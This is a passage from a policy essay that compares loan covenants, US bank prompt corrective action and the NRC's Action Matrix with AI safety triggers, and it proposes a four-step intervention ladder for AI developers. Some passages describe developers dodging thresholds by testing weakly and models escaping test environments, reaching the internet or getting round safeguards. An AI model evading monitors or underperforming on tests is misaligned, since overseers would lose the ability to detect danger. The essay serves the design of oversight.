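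Suppose a company owes $380 million and has promised to keep its debt at or below 4.0 times its annual earnings. With earnings of $100 million, the ratio is 3.8. The company then loses a large customer, and by the next test date its earnings have fallen to $90 million. The ratio is now 4.22, so the company is in breach even though it has not borrowed any more money.

The finance director reports the result to the lender in a *compliance certificate*, which shows how the company calculated the ratio. The borrower therefore tests itself, much as an AI developer does, but the lender sees the calculation. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) explains that a borrower that finds a breach must also notify the lender immediately.

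The company may be able to avoid a breach before the finance director signs. Many contracts allow *add-backs*, which are unusual costs that the borrower may add back to its earnings for the test. If the company spent $6 million closing a factory and the contract allows it to add back that cost, its earnings for the test are $96 million and it is no longer in breach.

| Test | Debt | Earnings counted | Ratio | Result at a limit of 4.0 |
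|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous quarter | $380m | $100m | 3.80 | Within the limit |
| This quarter | $380m | $90m | 4.22 | Breach |
| This quarter, with the add-back | $380m | $96m | 3.96 | Within the limit |

Any add-back of at least $5 million would have been enough, because $380 million is exactly four times $95 million. The add-back may be reasonable, since a factory closure is a one-time cost and $96 million could be the better guide to next year's earnings. The AI developer that wanted to strike 25 leaked questions from its weapons test also had a reasonable argument, but its engineer raised the leak only after the model had failed. The borrower and the lender had agreed which costs could be added back before either of them knew the result.

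Lenders and borrowers define these terms loan by loan. Chava and Roberts point out that "debt" may mean all debt, only long-term debt or only secured debt. As a result, outsiders often cannot tell from the public accounts whether a company is in breach. Ferracuti (2024) therefore collected by hand the limits and ratios that companies had disclosed themselves.

If the contract does not allow the add-back, it may still give the borrower a *cure period*, say 30 days, to fix the breach. The company would have to repay $20 million to bring its debt down to $360 million, four times its earnings. If it cannot raise the money in time, the breach becomes an *event of default*.

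The lender may then refuse to lend any more, seize whatever property secures the loan, or *accelerate* the debt, which means demanding all $380 million at once. Many of the company's other loans will have *cross-default* clauses, which give those lenders similar rights when the company defaults on other debt. Schwarcz (2025), in *Secondary-Default Remedies*, notes that such clauses often apply only above a set amount. If that amount is $500,000, a default on a $250,000 loan does not trigger the clause.

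Arithmetic and the terms both sides signed determine whether the borrower is in breach and what the lender may do about it. But these consequences are all rights, and the lender has to decide whether to use them.

### Tests on a schedule and tests before a step

The quarterly debt test is a *maintenance covenant*, which means the borrower must be within the limit on every test date. An *incurrence covenant* applies only when the borrower takes a particular step, such as issuing new debt. Loans to large companies usually have maintenance covenants, while bonds usually have incurrence covenants. If the company's limit of 4.0 were an incurrence covenant, a ratio of 4.22 would stop it from borrowing more but not put it in default.

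A safety test before release resembles an incurrence covenant, because a developer that fails it can carry on with everything except the release. OpenAI's proposed safety case before a large training run is similar but applies at an earlier step. Anthropic's testing at fixed intervals is closer to a maintenance covenant, as is OpenAI's almost continuous monitoring of its models during training.

A developer that tests a model only just before release misses dangers that appear earlier, as in OpenAI's incidents of July and September 2026. There is also a case for testing again after release, because people find better ways to prompt a model and connect it to new tools even if its weights stay the same. A result from January may therefore understate what the model can do in June.

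### What borrowers do near the limit

If breaches are costly, managers should try hard to avoid them. Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, tested this with a large database of private loans by comparing the number of borrowers just inside their covenant limits with the number just outside. An unusually large number were just inside, whereas the two numbers should be similar if managers made no effort to avoid a breach. Lenders also set the limits tightly, as tripwires, so borrowers often breached them without being in financial distress.

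Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the study with different ways of grouping borrowers, measuring the distance to the limit and testing for a jump. The original finding generally held up, though it was sensitive to how wide the groups were. It also held for 2000 to 2019. However, they found no support for it among the most common financial covenants. Managers may make less effort to avoid breaching these covenants, or researchers using standard definitions of debt and earnings may measure the ratios too crudely to see the clustering.

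A cluster of borrowers just inside a covenant limit could result from accounting tricks or from real changes in how the borrowers run their businesses. Roberts and Sufi doubt that managers can fool banks for long with accounting tricks, because loan contracts specify the accounting methods in detail and most borrowers will need to borrow again. They cite a survey suggesting that managers are more likely to take real steps to meet a target, such as cutting investment, than to manipulate the accounts.

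An AI developer can also get under a threshold either by removing dangerous material from the training data, which may make the model safer, or by putting less effort into drawing out the model's abilities during testing, which only improves the score. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which the developer did. For some time, AI regulators will also have too few results to find the kind of suspicious clusters that can be found in lenders' data, because a developer releases only a few frontier models a year.

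### What lenders do after a breach

A breach usually gives the lender more bargaining power, but the lender seldom demands repayment. The company in our example could not find $380 million at short notice, and if the lender insisted, the company would probably go bankrupt, which could cost the lender money too. Lenders therefore typically waive the breach temporarily, as Ebsim and colleagues describe, and attach conditions. They may require the borrower to take on less debt, cut capital spending or make fewer acquisitions, and they sometimes push for a new chief executive.

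The difficulty in measuring the effect of a breach is that companies in breach are often doing badly, and might have cut spending anyway. Chava and Roberts deal with this by comparing companies just on either side of the limit. If a company has promised to keep its net worth above $1 billion, it should be in much the same condition at $0.95 billion as at $1.05 billion, except that at $0.95 billion its lender can demand repayment. In simplified form, they estimate

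investment = β × breach + f(distance from the limit) + other factors

where *breach* is 1 if the company is past the limit and 0 otherwise. The smooth function f accounts for the gradual worsening of a company's condition as it approaches the limit and passes it. The coefficient β then captures any sudden change at the limit itself.

The study used loans from 1994 to 2005 with covenants on net worth or on the ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts, because accountants measure these in a standard way. After a breach, quarterly investment fell by about 1% of the company's capital, a 13% drop from its level before the breach. Almost all of the drop came from companies whose lenders had more reason to worry. Investment fell by 1.7% of capital at companies that were new to their lender, but by only 0.2% at companies with a long-standing lender.

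Borrowing changes even more sharply after a breach. Roberts and Sufi found that companies added net debt worth 0.8% of their assets each quarter in the year before a breach. Two quarters after the breach, they were reducing it by 0.25% a quarter. Poor finances alone do not explain this, because companies in breach cut their borrowing even when their debt was fairly low relative to earnings, while the most heavily indebted companies that were not in breach kept borrowing. About a third of the companies in breach reported that their lenders had reduced their credit, raised the interest rate or demanded more collateral. Only 4% left their lenders within two quarters, probably because no other lender would offer better terms.

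The lenders' influence seems to help the companies as well. In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) found that between 10% and 20% of the US companies they studied reported being in breach in any given year from 1996 to 2008. After a breach, companies made fewer acquisitions, paid out less to shareholders and changed their chief executives more often. Their operating results and share prices then improved, and Nini and colleagues conclude that lenders' actions raise the value of the average company in breach. But some recovery would be likely anyway, since companies tend to breach covenants after an unusually bad spell.

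Ebsim and colleagues find the same pattern in data up to 2016, with capital growing and earnings falling before a breach, and the reverse afterwards. They attribute this to managers expanding their companies wastefully until lenders stopped them. They also built a model of the economy to compare covenants, which give lenders control after a breach, with hard limits, which force a company to cut its borrowing as soon as it reaches the limit. In the model, tightening hard limits causes a sharp contraction, because every company near the limit cuts back whether or not its spending is wasteful. Tightening covenants by the same amount has a small, slightly positive effect.

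This is a good argument against fully automatic consequences, though it comes from a simulation. Like the hard limit, an automatic pause stops useful research along with the dangerous kind, whereas someone with discretion can stop just the dangerous research. But discretion works well in the model because the lender who has it gains by using it carefully.

In practice, lenders often don't enforce covenants when borrowers breach them. In *Lender Forbearance*, Bird, Ertan and colleagues (2020) compared borrowers' accounts with the covenant limits in 5,171 loan packages between 1996 and 2008, and checked whether the borrowers then reported a violation with material consequences. They estimate that lenders enforced only about 11% of breaches. The rate varied between 5% and 18% over the period and was highest when credit was tight, so whether a borrower faced consequences for the same ratio could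 depend on the year.

Lenders were less likely to act when the borrower could easily raise money elsewhere or when they had recently let the same borrower off. The enforcement rate was 4 percentage points lower when several banks had made the loan together and their voting rules made agreement harder. This suggests that an AI trigger would be weaker if it needed the consent of several bodies, or if whoever could enforce it had excused an earlier failure.

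The 11% figure is rough because, as Bird and colleagues acknowledge, they had to estimate many of the ratios and limits. It is compatible with the one in three companies that reported some response from their lenders, because that count leaves out undisclosed breaches. Records of disclosed breaches also contain errors. In *CovenantAI*, Saunders, Steffen and Verhoff (2025) trained a language model to find breaches in the filings of 11,851 companies, then checked by hand 102 cases where it disagreed with older datasets. The model was right in 79% of these cases, and the data from Roberts and Sufi were right in 45%. The older data are more accurate overall than this suggests, because these were all disputed cases, but individual estimates still deserve some caution.

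Saunders and colleagues also found that breaches in which the company got neither a waiver nor an amended contract within two quarters had become rare, at about 1% by the end of 2022. During the pandemic, many companies with good credit ratings had their contracts amended before they could breach them.

Lenders and borrowers normally change the terms of a loan even when nothing has gone wrong. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 credit agreements and found that the parties renegotiated the amount, interest rate or length of 75% of them before they expired, and of over 90% of those longer than a year. Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations involved a breach or a missed payment. Roberts, in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, reports that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, or once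 every nine months.

Anthropic has revised its safety policy more often than that, though frequent revision doesn't prove that a commitment is worthless. But a borrower needs the lender's agreement to change the terms, and often has to give something in return, while Anthropic can change its policy without any outsider's consent.

Loans do contain one kind of consequence that takes effect without a new decision. Under a *pricing grid*, the interest rate rises by a stated amount if, for example, the borrower's cash flow falls below a certain level. Some grids double the margin that the borrower pays above the benchmark rate. Still, a company can survive a higher interest rate much more easily than a demand to repay all its debt. Lenders have thus automated a consequence that does limited damage if it is triggered by mistake, as OpenAI did when it let software stop training jobs.

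### Fewer alarms and covenant-lite loans

Lenders have loosened their covenants a great deal since the 1990s. *Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023) finds that the share of US listed companies reporting a breach fell by roughly 70% between 1997 and 2019, mainly because lenders became more willing to miss early signs of trouble in return for fewer false alarms.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Of 1,000 borrowers, 50 are heading for serious trouble. Limiting debt to 4.0 times earnings catches 40 of them, along with 160 healthy companies. A limit of 5.0 catches only 20 troubled companies and 20 healthy ones. The looser limit avoids 140 pointless negotiations but misses 20 more troubled companies. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each. If a negotiation costs $100,000 and catching a troubled borrower early saves $500,000, the looser limit avoids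 $14 million in negotiation costs but gives up $10 million in savings from catching trouble early.

An AI regulator making the same calculation could reach the opposite answer, because missing one dangerous model can do far more harm than an unnecessary pause. The loosening of covenants is therefore little guide to where to set an AI threshold, except in showing that people who bear the burden of false alarms tend to raise the limit.

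The reason lenders changed their minds is less clear. Griffin and colleagues attribute the change mostly to a shift in the kinds of companies that are listed and borrow, but an earlier version of their paper, *Losing Control*, concluded that changes in the mix of listed companies could not explain the trend.

*Covenant-lite* loans have no financial maintenance covenants. The borrower's ratio can rise from 3.8 to 6 without giving the lender a right to intervene, as long as the borrower keeps up its payments and does not break another term. *Do Lenders Still Monitor* quotes the complaint that such a loan "takes away the canary in the coal mine." Lenders accept these terms because the riskier loans pay higher interest and fees, and because competition from other lenders weakens their bargaining power.

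A loose covenant need not be a bad deal for the lender. *Covenants, Interest Rates, and the Cost of Debt* (Hiemann, 2020) shows mathematically that, depending on the borrower, the best contract may combine strict covenants with low interest or loose covenants with high interest. Strict covenants suit borrowers who have more power than the lender to change how risky the business is. An AI developer is surely in this position, because it chooses what to train and how.

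Anthropic's policy became somewhat more like a covenant-lite loan in February 2026, when the company dropped its general pledge to pause. A lender would have asked for a higher interest rate in return, but the people who bore the extra risk from Anthropic's change were not asked to agree to it and received nothing for it.

### Harsh penalties for small breaches

Schwarcz uses the term *secondary defaults* for relatively minor or technical breaches that do not involve repaying the debt, such as paying property taxes late, delivering audited accounts late, or having the board pass a resolution that merely authorises a bankruptcy filing. Many contracts still give the lender the same rights after such a breach as if the borrower had stopped paying.

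US courts often strictly enforce clauses that let a lender demand full repayment after a default. In *Graf v. Hope Building Corporation* (New York, 1930), a company secretary miscalculated an interest payment, and the cheque was $401.87 short. The only officer who could sign another cheque was travelling in Europe. The secretary told the lender that the company would pay the difference when he returned, but before then the lender demanded the whole debt and began foreclosure. The court allowed it by four votes to three. Chief Judge Cardozo dissented, arguing that the lender had recognised an honest mistake and tried to profit from it by staying silent. *Graf* concerned a missed payment, but later courts extended its reasoning to breaches of secondary obligations.

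Schwarcz argues that these remedies can destroy a viable company and harm people outside the contract, and he prefers milder ones. The lender could give notice and a reasonable time to repair the breach, charge extra interest, or be required to negotiate in good faith. The contract could also bar the borrower from paying dividends, taking on new debt or making new investments until it complies. Schwarcz notes that he has served as an expert witness in a case about a secondary default, but says the article's views are his own and impartial.

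AI safety rules need this distinction too. If Anthropic had been required to withdraw its models for finishing a round of tests three days late, almost anyone in charge would have waived the penalty, and the next waiver would have been easier to grant. A milder penalty, such as barring Anthropic from offering the model to new customers until it completed the tests, would have been easier to impose consistently.

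Being lenient about late paperwork is risky because the delay may be deliberate. A borrower may deliver its accounts late because they are bad, and a developer may delay a test because it expects the model to fail. A short cure period followed by a serious consequence deals with both honest and deliberate delays. An honest developer that finishes three days late faces little penalty, while one that never runs the test ends up no better off than if its model had failed.

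### Where the analogy fails

Lenders make fairly cautious supervisors because of how they are paid. In Hiemann's model, a company that must repay an amount *m* ends up with cash *c*. The lender receives the smaller of *c* and *m*, and the owners keep whatever is left:

lender: min(c, m)  owners: max(c − m, 0)

Suppose our company owes $380 million and can choose between two plans. The safe plan leaves it with $420 million. The risky plan gives it an even chance of $700 million or $100 million, for an average of $400 million.

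| Plan | Average total | Average for the lender | Average for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $420m | $380m | $40m |
| Risky | $400m | $240m | $160m |

The owners prefer the risky plan even though it is worse overall, while the lender prefers the safe one. Giving the lender more power after a breach therefore makes the company more likely to choose the better plan.

People exposed to an AI accident are in some ways like the lender, since they bear much of the loss if a gamble fails and receive only part of the gain if it succeeds. But the lender objects to the risky plan because its own money is at stake, and it has no such reason to object when the risk falls on others. In the earlier example, the developer lost less by releasing the failed model than by pausing, because other people bore most of the harm. A bank that cared only about having its loan to this developer repaid would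 want the model released. A lender could write a safety covenant into the loan, but it would have little reason to enforce it unless an accident also threatened repayment.

Repayment gives lenders another protection that the public lacks. A lender that loses confidence in a borrower can recover some or all of its money and end the relationship. Even if it waits too long, it loses no more than it lent, and it may have charged interest for that risk. Nobody can withdraw in this way from the danger of a stolen or misused AI model, and compensation cannot reverse any deaths that result.

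Unlike a lender, the public has no contract with the developer. A lender negotiates the covenant's limit, receives the compliance certificate and can charge for a waiver. Someone who lives near the target of an attack planned with an AI model has none of these rights and may only be able to sue afterwards.

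## Step-by-step intervention rules in banking and nuclear power

People who live near a nuclear plant have no contract with its owner, but a regulator can shut the plant on their behalf. A regulator does not lose its own money when it acts too late, so it has less reason than a lender to act early. US bank and nuclear rules are both meant to make up for this with an *escalation ladder*, a series of thresholds, each triggering a stronger consequence than the last.

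### How supervisors let failing savings banks stay open

In the 1970s, American savings banks lent mostly through long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When market rates rose sharply around 1980, the banks had to pay depositors more than they earned, and hundreds became insolvent. Federal regulators could have closed them but mostly practised *forbearance*, which means choosing not to use a power they had grounds to use. They lowered capital requirements and loosened accounting rules, so that weak banks looked sound.

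Suppose a savings bank owes $1 billion to insured depositors and has assets worth $950 million. If regulators close it today, the government's insurance fund loses $50 million. If they wait, the owners have a reason to gamble, because their stake is already worthless. A property investment might give them a 40% chance of raising the assets to $1.05 billion and a 60% chance of reducing them to $750 million. The owners gain $20 million on average, but the fund's average loss triples to $150 million. Depositors won't stop the gamble by withdrawing their money, because the government has insured it.

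Regulators had their own reasons to wait. Closing a bank makes the loss visible at once, whereas a bank left open might recover, or might fail after the official in charge has left. The crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Supervisors of commercial banks were lenient too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) describes how supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. In about half the cases, the banks neither raised their capital nor fixed the causes of the problem. Banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used their strongest measures. GAO judged that supervisors could and should have been tougher in 37 of the 72 cases.

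GAO therefore recommended a "tripwire system" requiring supervisors to act when they found specific unsafe practices. Later that year, Congress adopted a series of escalating interventions called *prompt corrective action*. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* explains that the reform also required regulators to write safety standards on matters other than capital. But Congress tied the interventions themselves to capital, which is easier to measure than unsafe practices but usually changes only after they have begun.

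### The five capital categories

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left after it paid everyone else, so it is the amount the bank can lose before depositors or their insurer lose anything. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* sorts banks into five categories by capital and lets regulators set most of the thresholds. However, regulators must treat a bank as critically undercapitalised if its tangible equity falls below 2% of its assets, and they may set that threshold higher.

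These are the main ratios in the regulations, though the largest banks face additional ones:

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
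| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

The first three ratios compare capital with *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which a government bond counts for little or nothing and an ordinary business loan counts in full. Common equity is the narrowest measure of capital. Tier 1 adds some preferred shares, and total capital also adds items such as certain long-term debts. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with average total assets, whatever their risk. Failing any one test puts a bank in a lower category, so a bank with high risk-weighted ratios but a leverage ratio of 3.8% is undercapitalised.

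Some restrictions apply without an order from a regulator. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to decide on it. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not let its average assets grow from one quarter to the next. It also needs approval to buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets.

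When a bank becomes significantly undercapitalised, the regulator must take at least one action from a list, such as ordering the bank to shrink, give up a risky activity or dismiss its directors. The law presumes that the regulator will require new capital or a merger, restrict dealings with affiliated companies and cap the interest the bank pays on deposits. The regulator may omit one of these measures only if it determines that the measure would not help. The bank also needs written permission to pay its senior executives a bonus. An undercapitalised bank that submits no acceptable plan faces the same treatment, so it cannot gain by delaying the plan.

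Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank and sells it or winds it up. The regulator may instead appoint a conservator to run the bank, or take some other action, but only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees. If the regulator chooses some other action, it must also explain in writing why that action would work better. The decision to take that action lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again.

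The exceptions narrow after 270 days. If the bank remains critically undercapitalised on average over the next calendar quarter, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank has positive net worth, has largely kept to its plan, is profitable or has a lasting rise in earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The exception also requires the heads of both agencies to certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail.

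This is a strict "must act unless" rule. An official can still keep the bank open, but only by signing a prediction that may soon prove wrong. If the bank's failure then costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must normally report on the causes within six months. Regulators also have more freedom to be strict than to be lenient. After giving the bank notice and a chance to be heard, they may treat an unsafe bank much as if it were one category lower, but they have no equivalent power to move it up.

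### Why the rule still acted too late

The financial crisis was the first severe test of prompt corrective action. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counts more than 300 insured banks that had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund. Banks that went through prompt corrective action before failing cost the fund about as much, relative to their assets, as those that did not. If the process had worked as Congress hoped, regulators would have closed many of these banks while they still had enough capital to cover the losses.

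Forbearance by regulators explains some of this. In 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a large Californian savings bank, count $18 million received in May as if it had arrived in March. This kept the bank in the top category at the end of the quarter, but it failed in July. However, a review by the central bank's inspector general, Federal Reserve OIG (2011), found that regulators had generally applied the rule properly. It attributed the poor results to the sudden downturn and the limits of a rule based on capital.

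A bank's reported capital is a *lagging indicator*, meaning that it changes after the bank's condition does. A builder who borrowed in 2005 might run short of buyers in 2007 and stop paying in 2008. The bank's managers then estimate how much of the loan they will recover, and they have an incentive to be optimistic. Reported capital falls only when they record the loss.

Suppose a bank's true capital falls by 1% of its assets every quarter, and its reports run three quarters behind. By the time it reports 2%, its true capital is −1%, and the insurance fund will lose money even if the regulator closes the bank that day. Forcing the regulator to act immediately doesn't prevent this loss, because the regulator still gets the information too late. The regulator could close banks at a reported 5% instead, but it would also close sound banks whose capital had been steady at 4.5% for years.

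American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* reports that bankers welcomed the criticism because they had long complained about the emphasis on capital. However, a late warning from capital levels is a reason to look for earlier warnings, and doesn't show that banks need less capital. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) proposes a warning based on how well a bank could cover the losses on loans and other assets that have stopped paying. This should give supervisors more time when loans go bad, although it would have missed the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank, whose largest problem was bonds that were still paying in full.

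Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let it leave most of these losses out of its capital because it said it would hold the bonds until they matured. By the end of the year, those unrecorded losses came to about $15 billion, almost as much as its parent company's equity. Yet the parent's common equity ratio was about 12%, nearly twice what a bank needs to count as well capitalised.

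On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. They asked for about $100 billion more the next day, and the authorities closed the bank. It went from the top capital category to failure in two days, so the deadlines of 45, 90 and 270 days never applied.

An AI test can lag in the same way. Testers may need weeks to find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability, while the developer's staff are already using it. If they test an earlier version, the current model may have crossed the threshold by the time the results arrive. A rule that forces a pause on the day a model fails cannot make up for either delay.

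### Coloured findings and the Action Matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a step-by-step intervention system called the Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. Its inspectors look for faults at each plant, and the owner submits nearly two dozen performance indicators every quarter, according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024). The NRC gives each result a colour, from Green for very low safety significance through White and Yellow to Red.

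Where engineers can calculate a fault's effect, the colour traditionally depends on how much the fault adds to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, White up to one in 100,000, Yellow up to one in 10,000, and Red anything higher.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 30 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. Suppose also that losing all power always damages the core. One generator is then broken for a month before anyone notices. The chance of losing outside power in that month is one in 360, and the chance that the other generator also fails is one in 50, so the chance of core damage is one in 18,000. With both generators working, it would have been about one in 900,000. Almost all of the risk therefore comes from the fault, and the finding is Yellow.

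The colours determine a plant's column in a table called the Action Matrix. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) gives the columns in force since May 2026:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the column adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the owner identified itself | Nothing beyond routine inspection |
| 2 | One or more other White results | The NRC inspects how the owner has explained and corrected the fault |
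| 3 | One Yellow result | A wider inspection, including the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | An in-depth inspection that covers the plant's safety culture, and a formal letter recording what the owner must do |
| 5 | The NRC is no longer reasonably sure that the owner can or will protect the public | The plant may not run, and the NRC orders it to shut down |

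The NRC has little choice in the lower columns, where a given set of colours leads to a given inspection, but much more at the top. In column 4 it must issue the letter, but it only has to consider stronger measures such as a shutdown order. Column 5 depends on a judgment about the owner, so no number of Red findings is enough to put a plant there. Bank law does the opposite and sets its strictest deadlines for the weakest banks. One reason may be that shutting down a plant cuts off electricity and is expensive to reverse if the alarm proves false, though closing a bank is also expensive.

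The NRC's rules are clearer than most AI pauses about when a consequence ends. If a performance indicator turns White and then improves by itself, the NRC opens a substitute finding to keep the plant in column 2 until the inspection is complete. A good score is also not enough to leave column 4, because the owner must meet the conditions in the letter, which the NRC's staff should make "as clear and objective as possible".

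The owner gains little by contesting a finding, because it stays in force during an appeal and counts from the quarter in which inspectors first reported it, even if the NRC takes months to settle the colour. When the NRC wants to do more or less than the matrix prescribes, a regional office must explain why in writing and the agency's executive director must approve. The explanation is public.

Even so, the coloured findings can lag behind actual conditions as badly as bank capital does. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* recounts that the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had only Green results in the first quarter of 2002. That quarter, workers found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and the plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC had also shown forbearance when its staff drafted an order to shut the plant for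 inspection by the end of 2001 but then let the owner keep running it until February.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, also complained that nearly 20% of reactors had spent at least 40% of the ladder's first decade in the "penalty box" of extra inspections. This may mean that the inspections do too little to make owners improve, or that the NRC is rightly reluctant to end them.

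### How the NRC loosened the ladder in 2026

Before the 2026 revision, three White results in the same area of performance moved a plant to column 3. The commissioners ended this rule in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), and White results now leave a plant in column 2 no matter how many it has. The staff had argued in NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) that the change would make little difference, because no plant had moved to column 3 for that reason since 2015. Only two plants had moved there for any reason since 2016.

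A threshold that nobody crosses may be unnecessary, or it may be working as a deterrent. An owner with two White results used to have a strong reason to avoid a third, and now has a weaker one. The figures cannot show which explanation is right.

The commissioners also stopped counting White findings that plant owners identify themselves, although inspectors still check the repairs. About 20% of past White findings might have qualified for this exemption. This seems a better change because owners know their plants best and will look harder for faults if finding one does not count against them.

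In a larger change, the NRC (2026) expects to cut routine inspection hours by 38%, citing the industry's strong safety record. The cut responds to a 2024 law and a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the cut in security inspections at 50%. By 2028, plant owners will also take over the mock attacks that test their guards, with the NRC observing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

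Fewer inspections can weaken the ladder even if its thresholds stay the same. If inspectors spend less time at a plant, they will probably find fewer faults, and the plant will stay in column 1 whether or not it has become safer. The commissioners did tell the staff to support any reductions with data. An AI regulator could weaken a trigger in the same way by cutting the hours its testers spend on each model.

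### When safety equipment is out of service

The nearest thing to an automatic shutdown in nuclear power comes from each reactor's licence rather than the Action Matrix. The licence sets *operating limits* on which safety equipment must be working and how long the plant may run without it. At many US plants, if one of two emergency generators breaks down, staff have 72 hours to repair it. If they fail, they must stop the nuclear reaction within another six hours and bring the reactor to a cold shutdown within 36.

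Staff don't have to show that an accident is likely, and they don't wait for the NRC to decide. The licence also covers unforeseen combinations of faults. If an operating limit is breached and the licence gives no instructions for that case, staff must begin within an hour to prepare for shutdown. If the owner asks, the NRC can excuse a plant temporarily, for example when a sudden shutdown would be riskier than a few more hours of operation.

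This works because a broken generator is much easier to recognise than a dangerous plant. A broken generator also gives warning before any harm, whereas a bank's capital falls after it has lost money. Someone still has to admit that the generator is broken, but staff test it regularly and the result is hard to dispute.

AI developers could adopt this kind of rule now. A company may be unable to tell whether its model would try to break out of a research environment, but it knows whether its monitoring software is running. It could promise to stop every agent within 30 minutes of losing that monitoring. OpenAI's controls already stop training when they detect that a model has reached the internet. An operating limit would stop training earlier, when the company could no longer be sure of detecting that access.

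### A four-step ladder for an AI developer

The following intervention steps borrow from both industries. The figures are illustrative, and a law or contract would have to give a regulator the powers these steps require.

| Step | What brings it on | Consequence | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closer testing | A score within 10 points of failure, or a test more than seven days late | Outside testers repeat the test, and then test the model every month | Two results in a row outside the 10-point margin |
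| 2. Limits on use | A second late test, or a safeguard that fails its own test | No new customers, internal use only with full monitoring, and a repair plan within 30 days | Outside testers confirm the repair |
| 3. Pause in release and training | A failed test of a dangerous ability without the required safeguards, an escape from a test environment, or no acceptable repair plan by the deadline | The developer stops training the model further and does not release it, or withdraws it if it is already on sale | The regulator accepts a safety case |
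| 4. Suspension | Evidence of imminent serious harm, or 90 days at step 3 without an accepted safety case | The regulator orders the developer to stop all use of the model, including internal use, and to secure its weights | The regulator inspects the repairs and lifts the order in writing |

The developer's model scored 64% in June on a test with a failing mark of 60%. If an earlier version had scored 52% in March, outside testers would have repeated the test in the spring and would probably have found the 25 leaked questions then, when no launch depended on the result. The June score would have led straight to step 3 if the safeguards were not ready.

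The first two steps could take effect without an order, like the limits on an undercapitalised bank's growth, because applying them by mistake would do the developer fairly little harm. Step 3 should be the default, with exceptions that lapse unless the regulator renews them in writing. Suspension for imminent harm needs someone's judgment, as column 5 does, but the 90-day deadline gives the regulator a reason to decide within that time.

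The regulator must also be able to start at any step of intervention. A nuclear plant can go directly to column 4 after one Red finding, and an AI model could go from harmless to dangerous in a single training run. A regulator that insisted on starting with closer testing would act too late, as supervisors did with Silicon Valley Bank.

AI safety rules can borrow most of their procedure from banking and nuclear power without using either industry's figures. They can treat a late plan as a failure, keep a finding in force during an appeal, give developers credit for reporting their own faults, and require someone to inspect the repair before the intervention ends.

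The thresholds are harder to transfer to AI. Almost 3,000 US banks and savings banks failed between 1980 and 1994, so regulators had plenty of evidence about how much capital a failing bank loses, yet they still set levels that left the insurance fund with large losses. Serious reactor accidents are much rarer, but engineers can estimate their likelihood from long records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. In the earlier example, running for 72 hours with one broken generator carries a risk of core damage of about one in 180,000. A regulator can use that figure to decide whether 72 hours is reasonable.

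Nobody can yet do the same calculation for an AI model. Its safeguards have a short history, developers change them often, and a new way of tricking the model can defeat a filter that worked the day before. Unlike a generator's failures, a model's may also be deliberate, because users may attack the safeguards and the model itself may try to get round them. The 10-point margin and the 90 days in the ladder are therefore guesses. A regulator could start with cautious figures and revise them as test results and incidents accumulate, provided developers have to report both.

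## Setting a threshold and testing against it

The ladder's 60% failing mark and 10-point margin are invented, and choosing better figures starts with deciding what to measure. A trigger can depend on the computing power used in training, the model's measured abilities, a failed safeguard, an incident, or a test that the developer missed or refused.

### Five conditions that can set off a trigger

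| Condition | How early it warns | How precise it is | How easily a developer can shift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts | Very, if the rules say what counts | Fairly easily, by getting more ability out of the same training |
| Measured capability | During training or before release | Rough | Easily, by testing weakly |
| Failed safeguard | Before release, if testers attack it in time | Good for known attacks, poor for new ones | Fairly easily, by choosing mild attacks |
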